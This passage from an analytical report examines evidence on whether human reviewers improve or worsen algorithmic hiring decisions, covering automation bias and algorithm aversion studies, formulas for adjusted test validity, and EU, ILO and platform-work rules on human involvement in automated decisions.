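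The employer who interviews 100 of 1,000 applicants would see about 27 of the 100 who would do the job best if the selection method had a validity of 0.40, and about 21 if it had a validity of 0.28.

The human judges in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. But the evidence about job performance is limited to nine samples. The largest gap, 0.78 against 0.35, comes from a group of 35 people. Another sample compares a formula from one review with human ratings from a different review, so it is unclear whether both used the same information. Still, the formula did better in all nine, though by only 0.02 in one.

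### Why people do worse

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a theory that compares the weight a person gives each piece of information with the weight that would predict best. People give too much weight to whatever stands out, perhaps a confident manner, and they change their weights from one applicant to the next. A recruiter may, without deciding to, count experience heavily for one candidate and hardly at all for another.

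Researchers have measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by working out from a judge's past ratings the average weight the judge gave to each piece of information, then applying those weights by formula. The formula consistently predicts better than the judge. Evidently the judge's general approach was sound enough, and most departures from it were mistakes. Some departures could still reflect insight, but according to a 2008 review that Kuncel and colleagues cite, such insights typically add little or nothing.

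If consistency is the formula's main advantage over recruiters, some software lacks it. Privacy International found an algorithm that scored identical CVs differently, which is a form of the same inconsistency.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In these comparisons, the person normally judges without seeing the formula's answer, but a manager who reviews rejections already has the score and must decide whether to depart from it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied such managers at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work.

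Applicants took an online test of skills, personality and reasoning, and software marked each of them green, yellow or red. Nearly half were green and a fifth were red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, because turnover was expensive. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test made hires stay about 25 per cent longer, so managers chose better with it.

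Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow recruit was chosen over the four remaining greens, which makes four exceptions. If the manager had hired two yellows, each would have been chosen over five greens, making ten exceptions, the maximum. The exception rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with many green applicants and those with few. The average rate was 22 per cent.

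Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. The researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the number of applicants and the colours the test gave them. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, about 10 percentage points, was associated with recruits staying for 6 or 7 per cent less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

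The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14 per cent longer than the red one, and yellows stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow one, but this difference is too uncertain to rely on.

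Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the recruits, and found no sign that exceptions improved it.

The study shows that managers who made more exceptions generally got worse results. It does not show that every exception was a mistake, or that the firms would have done better by allowing none. The firms did not assign discretion at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, citing evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals notice quality that CVs and other figures do not capture.

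### Experiments with AI interviews

The experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs compared two ways of collecting information about applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that 8.70 per cent of applicants received an offer if the firm assigned them to a human interviewer, and 9.73 per cent if it assigned them to the AI. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups, using the interview and a standard test, so the difference is not evidence that software selects better than people.

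Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, and the extra offers do not seem to have gone to worse candidates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start the job and 6 per cent more likely to still be there a month later. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the AI group's recruits were no less productive, and attribute the gains largely to more consistent interviews.

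The lesson resembles that of the lens model, but applies to the earlier stage of gathering information. A human interviewer may forget a question or spend ten minutes on one topic, so the person deciding has different information about each applicant. After AI interviews, the recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

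*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) also varied the information that people received. At a recruitment platform, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the CV and a score calculated from it, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed, against 29 per cent of the others. The margin of error for this difference is wide, from roughly 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the platform, and the study measured success by the hiring manager's opinion, not by performance in the job.

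*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a person with a machine. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews using the same criteria. A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see whether the applicants had found a new job and how senior it was. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they marked the later ones.

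An applicant who finds a job may not do it well. The tool's supplier also serves most of the largest American companies, so some applicants may have got their new jobs because another employer used similar software, though the study gives no figures on this. The tool's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that human experts had rated. Like the formula that copies a judge's habits, it may do better than individual recruiters because it applies the views of many recruiters more consistently than any one of them does.

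### How good an adjustment has to be

Suppose a test score has a validity of r, meaning that it correlates r with later performance, and a manager adds or subtracts points for reasons unrelated to the score. The adjustments have a validity of s and a variance k times that of the scores.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the adjustments have one of √k. The covariance between the adjusted score and performance, with performance also scaled to a standard deviation of 1, is then r + s√k. Because scores and adjustments are unrelated, their variances add up to 1 + k. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the adjusted scores gives their validity:

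(r + s√k) / √(1 + k)

In a hypothetical example, a manager adjusts applicants' scores on a test with a validity of 0.40, and the adjustments have 0.6 times the variance of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the adjustments have a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the manager moves roughly a third of the applicants up or down by more than 15 points. The validity of the adjusted scores falls to 0.40/1.265, or 0.32, if the adjustments are unrelated to performance, but rises to 0.44 if the adjustments have a validity of 0.20.

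The adjustments improve the selection only if s is greater than r(√(1 + k) − 1)/√k, which is about 0.14 here. This is a low threshold, only a third of the test's validity. With a test of validity 0.20, an s of 0.07 would be enough, so human judgement has the best chance of helping where the test is poor.

The formula also shows that the results on job performance could arise without any insight from the judges. If k is 1 and s is 0, a validity of 0.40 falls to 0.28, the average for human judgement in the table above. The judges in those studies did as badly as if they had started from the formula's predictions and added equally large random adjustments, but using the wrong weights could have had the same effect.

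The size of the adjustments matters as well as their quality. The next table keeps the test's validity at 0.40 and the standard deviation of the scores at 20 points:

| Standard deviation of adjustments | k | Validity if s = 0 | Validity if s = 0.10 | Validity if s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 10 points | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 15.5 points | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

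If a manager has a little insight (s = 0.10), small changes improve the selection slightly, but large changes make it worse. Small changes do little harm even if the manager has no insight.

### Flawed ratings and rare facts

Defenders of human judgement can object that researchers usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are also human judgements and often poor ones. Random errors in the ratings would make both methods look less accurate than they are, but in the same proportion, so such errors cannot explain the gap between the methods. Bias is a more serious problem, because if supervisors favour people who resemble themselves, a formula with weights calculated from their ratings will also give those people higher scores, and part of its apparent accuracy will come from predicting favouritism.

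This objection is weaker against simpler formulas. In five of the nine job performance samples, the researchers gave every piece of information equal weight instead of fitting the formula to anyone's ratings. The formula still did better than the human judges in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12. The study of managers' exceptions used length of stay rather than ratings, though that measure has its own faults, since a good worker may leave for a better job.

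Another objection is that formulas miss rare facts. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A formula may reliably predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The applicant whose night shifts lowered her sociability score is a similar case.

Correcting such cases probably does little harm to the selection as a whole, provided they really are rare. Suppose a manager finds a special reason to add 30 points to the scores of 20 of the 1,000 applicants. If all 20 corrections are exactly right, the calculated validity of the selection rises from 0.40 to about 0.41. If they are unrelated to performance, it falls to 0.39. The employer would hardly notice either way, but the correction may decide whether those 20 applicants get an interview. A correlation over 1,000 people is a poor measure of what the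 correction is worth to them. Someone who believes that employers owe each applicant individual consideration can accept all the research and still want the manager to review the scores.

Managers seem to treat too many cases as exceptional. Their average exception rate of 22 per cent is hard to explain by rare facts alone, and if such facts were the usual reason for exceptions, the managers who made the most exceptions should not have had the worst results.

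### Judgement before the formula

Even when selection follows a strict formula, people must decide what the job requires, which tests to use and how much each should count. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well but combine it badly, and that experts should therefore spend their time collecting it. For example, an interviewer can ask an applicant about her night shifts and rate her teamwork based on her answer. That rating can then be included in the formula.

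Experts can also choose the weights when an employer has hired too few people to calculate them, preferably by averaging several opinions. Kuncel and colleagues note that a formula continues to predict well after large changes in its weights, as long as no weight changes from positive to negative. They use this to answer the worry that a formula goes out of date when the job changes, and add that an expert who notices a change can revise the weights.

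However, designing a system well does not count as human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. The law requires human judgement at the stage where the research finds it least reliable.

### Would the law accept limited discretion?

Few assessors want to give up their discretion entirely. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2 per cent of those who assessed individual candidates relied purely on formulas, while nearly half combined formulas with their own judgement. They therefore suggest several compromises.

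One option when there are many applicants is to let a formula screen out all but a final group. The employer with 1,000 applicants did this, so its 900 rejections would need an exception in the EU or safeguards in Britain.

Another suggestion is for experts to start from the formula's score and make only limited adjustments. If the employer lets the manager add at most five points, the table above suggests that the risk is small, and the applicant with 70 points could get her interview. But if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, only about 50 of the 900 rejected applicants are within five points of the cut-off. The manager could not change the result for the other 850, even after reading their applications in full. Because the manager would lack the authority that the ICO's draft criteria require, these 850 rejections would probably still count as solely automated.

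The employer could limit the number of exceptions instead of their size. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which such a cap is sometimes the best policy. If the manager may rescue any 20 applicants, every applicant is eligible for rescue at the start, which fits the law better. But once the manager has rescued 20, the next applicant cannot be rescued, even with a good case. The employer could reduce this problem by having the manager read all the applications before choosing the 20.

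Requiring managers to give reasons looks safer than either cap. The manager may overrule any score by any amount, but must write down a fact about the applicant that the formula left out. Kuncel and colleagues recommend recording reasons so that the employer can later check whether the exceptions turned out well. The APA asked psychologists for much the same restraint in its 1986 guidelines. The manager would have full authority over every case, and the written reasons would help to prove that the manager had used it. However, the employer must keep the paperwork light enough that managers don't approve every score to avoid it.

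The arrangement that best fits the research may be the hardest to reconcile with the law. In this arrangement, a manager reads each application and rates it from 1 to 10 without seeing the test score. The formula gives this rating a fixed weight, such as 20 per cent, and nobody may change the total. A person has considered every applicant and influenced every score, which may satisfy Bygrave's test of real influence, at least for applicants whom a different rating would have lifted above the cut-off. But the ICO's draft requires someone to review the result before the rejection goes out, and here nobody does. Although the system's results partly reflect a manager's opinion, the employer would also be applying them strictly, which the European Commission objected to in 1992.

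## Whether reviewers notice the computer's mistakes

The ICO's draft requires a manager to review the software's result before a rejection goes out. This review protects applicants from faulty software only if the manager notices when the result is wrong.

The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. A manager makes an error of omission by never opening a good applicant's file because the software did not flag it. A manager makes an error of commission by rejecting an applicant because of her score after reading a file that shows she is suitable.

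### Time, anchoring, trust and blame

Lack of time is a plausible explanation, because a manager with 29 seconds for each applicant can read the score but not the answers behind it. However, researchers have not settled whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the earlier findings as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

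A score can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A manager who would have rated an application 7 out of 10 may look for its weaknesses after seeing a score of 58. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that reviewers may then try to confirm the score instead of assessing the evidence independently.

Trust has a similar effect, because software that has usually been right makes checking look like a waste of time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as a choice by a recruiter who wants to be right but finds checking tiresome. If being right is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts C, the recruiter checks only when the AI leaves the chance that an applicant is good somewhere between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, a recruiter whose AI leaves them 75 per cent sure will check, and will get every case right because checking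 in this model always reveals the truth. A recruiter whose better AI leaves them 85 per cent sure will not check, and will get 85 per cent right. Real checking is much less reliable, so the model shows why people might stop checking, but not how many mistakes they would have caught.

Finally, a manager may fear blame. Managers who wrongly overrule a score have to answer for the mistake alone, whereas they can blame the score if they follow it and it is wrong. The Nevada referees have this incentive to agree with the AI, because their agency would investigate each disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Presumably, managers have more reason to read the file if they must justify every decision than if they must justify only their disagreements with the score, which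 they can avoid by following it.

### Equally good candidates and a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct an AI that favours one racial group. The 528 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. Each had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Participants did this four times for different jobs, first without AI and then with AI recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

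Participants had to choose three people, so those who picked only qualified candidates always took two from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, they chose two White candidates 49 per cent of the time without AI. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only those from the other group. When the AI was moderately biased, the researchers found no significant difference between its preferences and people's choices.

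The 90 per cent figure is the share of choices with a White majority, so it makes the effect on each candidate look larger than it was. If 90 per cent of choices include both White candidates and one of the other two, and the remaining 10 per cent include one White candidate and both of the others, each White candidate has a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55 per cent chance. Without AI, every candidate's chance was about 75 per cent. The 40-point gap between equally qualified candidates is still very large.

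The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants chose a White majority about 45 percentage points less often than people without AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson concluded that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

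However, the participants were not ignoring evidence, because the four candidates were equally good and any three of them were a defensible choice. The recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker. The bias was visible only as a pattern over many choices, and each participant saw just one moderately biased set and one severely biased set. A manager who reads files one at a time has the same difficulty, because nothing in an applicant's file shows that the software would have scored her higher under another name.

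Some participants were also careless. In 345 of the 2,300 trials (15 per cent), they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, and others affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

For an experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

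Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one of three versions, and the instructions stated how accurate the recruiter's version was. In the first 12 rounds, recruiters learned after each decision whether it was correct. The table shows the results for the remaining 32 rounds, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are approximate because they come from statistical estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.

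| Software | Accuracy of the software | Recruiters followed it | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, a statistically solid difference. The evidence for the more famous claim, that they also made worse decisions, is much less solid. The two groups were about equally accurate on the yes-or-no question of whom to interview. The group with the weaker AI did better only on a scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that result was borderline significant.

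Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also notes that the instructions described the two versions in different words, such as "very pleased" and "pleased", so nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or the praise. His main lesson is that recruiters given an 85 per cent accurate tool made decisions that were only about 74 per cent accurate, so on this task the employer would have done better using the tool alone.

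### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. They were told the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

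The applicants were real people who had earlier done a short task. Those seeking a "job" had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and the professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. One group of professionals decided without AI. Another had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The third had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

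Participants took little notice of either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

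Yet the biased advice had an effect. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Biased advice can shift choices even if people seldom follow it, as long as it always favours the same group. If software recommends the man in every pair, and people follow it once in ten pairs and otherwise choose evenly, they pick the woman in 45 pairs out of 100 instead of 50.

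Neither version stopped participants from favouring their own nationality. The European Commission's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The Commission had assumed in 1992 that human judgement would protect people.

### Overruling good advice and following bad advice

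The same people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Accepting the computer's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong are separate judgements, and a recruiter, who has to make both, can be bad at each.

Dell'Acqua's averages for the better AI make it possible to estimate both. If recruiters followed 74 of every 100 recommendations and were right about 74 times, and the AI was right 85 times, the cases divide roughly as follows:

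| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters followed it | 67 | 7 |
| Recruiters overruled it | 18 | 8 |

Recruiters caught about half the AI's mistakes but made more than twice as many new ones. This split is a rough estimate, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own. For recruiters given the near-perfect AI, however, nearly every departure from its advice was a mistake, and they still overruled about 15 per cent of it after eight practice rounds that showed how good it was.

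Which error people make seems to depend on whether they already have an opinion. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so they took the AI's suggestion. The Italian and German professionals had clear preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its suggestions matched them. Confidence also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research showing that people align with a system when they trust it more than their own judgement, and that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when it differed from the software's.

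Unfortunately, this suggests that recruiting managers will accept a wrong score when they find the applicant unremarkable, and overrule a correct one when they have taken a liking to the applicant. The applicant with 70 points would have her score overruled if her file happened to impress someone, whether or not the score was wrong.

The participants' stake in the task may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias used experts doing their own kind of work. A recruiter who will work with the new employee may therefore be more alert than Wilson's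 participants, though a recruiter who rejects hundreds of applicants a week has less at stake than those experts.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) is more favourable to human involvement. Unlike the experiments, it studies a real recruitment platform, comparing gender bias when recruiters search for candidates by hand, when AI matches candidates to jobs, and when the two are combined. It stresses the importance of human oversight for reducing bias. But a fairer overall result does not show that recruiters notice when the software is wrong about a particular candidate.

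### Forty-five wrong rejections

Suppose that 45 of the employer's 900 rejections are mistakes, and that the reviewers open a random 10 per cent of the files and recognise half the mistakes in them. The 90 files contain 4.5 mistakes on average, so the reviewers correct about two, and about 43 people stay wrongly rejected.

The number of people rescued is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share of files opened and the share of mistakes recognised in those files, or 45 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.25. If reviewers recognised every mistake in the same 90 files, they would rescue only four or five people, whereas opening every file would let them rescue 22 or 23, even if they still recognised only half the mistakes.

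But opening every file leaves less time for each. In eight hours, a manager can spend more than five minutes on each of 90 files, or 32 seconds on each of 900. If the manager recognises only a tenth of the mistakes at the faster speed, the full review still finds four or five people who were wrongly rejected, about twice as many as the slower review. However, if the manager also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct rejections, about two people who should have been rejected get interviews after the slower review, and about 17 after the full review.

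### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Green argues that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes people comfortable with bad software. His survey covers 41 laws and official documents on algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He finds that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight described, and that most of the evidence suggests people cannot.

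American judges often override risk scores that favour release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. In Detroit, the police arrested a man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than those who operated it.

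A reviewer can reassure the public without catching any of the computer's mistakes. In a survey cited by the ICO, 91 per cent of British adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. An employer can answer that concern by saying that a manager approves every rejection, but the manager's approval does not show whether the questionnaire works.

Green also finds a contradiction in such policies. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence partly because he would have received the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any is pointless. This is a fair criticism of the court, but not a decisive argument against decision support in general, because an employer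 can consistently want a test to change some decisions without settling all of them.

His objection that any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the letter of the GDPR's rule is also out of date, because the Amsterdam appeal court has since refused to accept purely symbolic involvement.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that the evidence is mixed, since operators have spotted errors in some settings, and that researchers should find out what makes this possible. Green himself mentions an American child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of its software's errors. His evidence is also about results, so it doesn't count against the argument from respect, though anyone who relies on that argument still has to worry about the false reassurance.

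Walter (2023) proposes a middle position, which is to test whether oversight prevents harm and not to rely on it if the tests show that it fails. That seems right, and it would require an employer to show how many wrong scores a manager found, rather than only that the manager reviewed the scores.

### What might improve review

Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. This should make them less likely to anchor on the suggestion, but it also gives them an opinion to defend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets and members of the public made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Judging first is therefore most useful where the software is poor. With good software, it may cause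 people to reject correct advice more often than it stops them from accepting incorrect advice.

Green cites experiments in which explaining the software's reasoning made people trust its wrong recommendations more. The kind of explanation may matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports better results from explanations specifically about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions.

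Software can also show how unsure it is. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare withholding an uncertain prediction, so that the person decides unaided, with showing it alongside a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for an estimated probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5, and is 0 when the software is certain. An employer that flagged predictions with entropy above 0.8 would flag every applicant whose estimated chance of doing well was between about 24 and 76 per cent.

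Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds but are unsure whether it improves decisions, because people struggle to interpret such information. The software may also mostly flag people from groups on which it has little data. Flags show only the uncertainty that the software can calculate. The night worker's answers produced a clear sociability score, so nothing would have triggered a flag.

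Wilson and colleagues tested a cheaper intervention, in which some participants first took an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but the evidence is weak because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

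More time does not help if reviewers don't use it. Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, minus the time taken by the instructions and a questionnaire. They spent about 20 seconds on each, and 30 if they had reason to distrust the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, an understanding of the system, self-control and the right intentions. The ICO's draft deals mainly with power and understanding. Self-control and intentions depend more on how the employer organises the work, such as whether one person has to read 900 rejections in a day.

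Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers monitor overrides. If a manager passes 12 per cent of the men just below the cut-off but only 6 per cent of the women, the records together may show a bias that is not visible in any single file. The professionals they interviewed also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This discourages overrides unless reviewers must also justify agreeing with the computer.

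Besides exposing rubber-stamping, invented applicants with wrong scores can help an employer estimate how many real mistakes a review misses. Suppose the employer adds 20 who are clearly suitable but have low scores, and the manager rescues 10 of them. If the manager also correctly rescues 12 real applicants, about 12 more wrongly rejected people probably remain. The estimate is reliable only if the invented mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Any manager would notice an excellent candidate with a score of 3 but might miss the applicant with 70 points.

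## How far later laws follow from the principle

Later laws on automated decisions differ in how they treat human involvement. Some require a person to make certain decisions. The EU's AI Act requires only that a person can oversee the system, and several American rules apply only if people play little or no part in the decision.

All of these laws somewhat resemble the French rule of 1978, but that is weak evidence that they derive from it, because lawmakers with the same concern may independently adopt similar rules. The French law's influence on the GDPR, through the 1995 Directive, is well documented. The evidence for other laws varies.

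In 2000 the principle seemed as if it might not spread beyond Europe. Bygrave noted that it was missing from Safe Harbor, the agreement that let American companies receive European data, although the EU's data protection authorities had wanted it included. He therefore expected the EU not to require it of other countries either. Legislators in Canada and Australia had recently left it out of their new federal privacy bills.

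### Laws that require a person to decide

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The ILO's secretariat published a code on workers' data in 1997, two years after the Directive. The code says that employers should not base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing. Bygrave treats it as applying the Directive's principle to the workplace. The wording is so close to the Directive's that the secretariat is unlikely to have come up with the rule independently.

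The code is stricter than the Directive in some respects. It counts job applicants as workers and makes no exception for contracts. Under the ILO's *General principles*, workers may not waive their privacy rights, so an employer could not rely on an applicant's consent. The principles also state that data from electronic monitoring should not be the only factors in evaluating performance. A manager who studies an employee's keystroke counts for an hour and dismisses her on that evidence alone has exercised judgement, but has still departed from the code. The European Commission's examples of 1992 left it unclear whether an employer had to consider more information or give the decision more thought, whereas the code calls for more information.

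The ILO code is not binding, as its *Preface* acknowledges, but a draft of the Council of Europe's 2015 employment recommendation cites it in the preamble.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 binds member states, but covers only companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm.

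The Directive's rules on algorithms clearly descend from the principle. They build on the GDPR, and the EU adopted the Directive partly under its treaty power over data protection. They go further than the GDPR by covering software that supports decisions as well as software that takes them. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protection addresses one reason reviewers may follow a score, the fear of being blamed for overruling it.

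The Directive also requires a person to decide before the platform suspends an account, even briefly, which settles a question of timing that the Dutch case against Uber raised. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If their answers are accurate, roughly 15 in every 100 workers surveyed lost access to work over something they were later cleared of.

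Article 10 does not say how carefully the person must decide, so a person could still rubber-stamp the computer's decision. It also does not clearly cover hiring. A platform that turns down a new courier has no account or contract to end, so the courier would have to argue that the rejection does equivalent harm.

Another part of the Directive may help applicants more. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, starting from recruitment. This would clearly stop software from judging whether an applicant sounds anxious. It is less clear whether the ban covers a questionnaire about conscientiousness, which is a lasting trait and not obviously a "state". If it does, the platform could not make the processing lawful by having a manager read every answer. The Council of Europe's drafters were similarly concerned in 1989 that some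 tests intrude on privacy whoever makes the decision.

Rankings are another difficulty, because there may be no single decision for a person to take. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes how many freelancers on marketplaces such as Upwork and Taskrabbit stay registered for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings shape who gets offered jobs, so the platform need not suspend anyone. The European Commission's example of the ranked list raised much the same problem, although there the employer drew up the list for one vacancy and an applicant at least learned that she had not got it.

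Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the Directive. The main provisions of the Czech government's draft would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Until a state writes the Directive into its law, workers there generally cannot enforce it against a private platform, though they can still rely on the GDPR.

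### The ILO's move to review on request

In June 2026 the ILO adopted its first binding standard on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Bot Populi reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and fourteen others abstained, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Japan.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), Convention No. 193, requires less human involvement than the 1997 code, which called for a person to be involved before the decision. Under Article 15, software may suspend a worker's account or withhold pay, and the Convention provides for a person only afterwards, if the worker asks. She can ask for a review "as appropriate" and for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm her working arrangements or access to work. States must ensure that platforms have "appropriate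 human involvement" in carrying this out.

The text does not expressly require a person to do the reviewing. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a person must, because a worker has not had a real review if software reconsiders the case with the same data and logic. In his view the reviewer must be able to consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. This is a sensible reading, but De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may read the words differently. The two sides' spokespersons negotiated Article 15 behind closed doors, so the record gives little evidence of what they meant.

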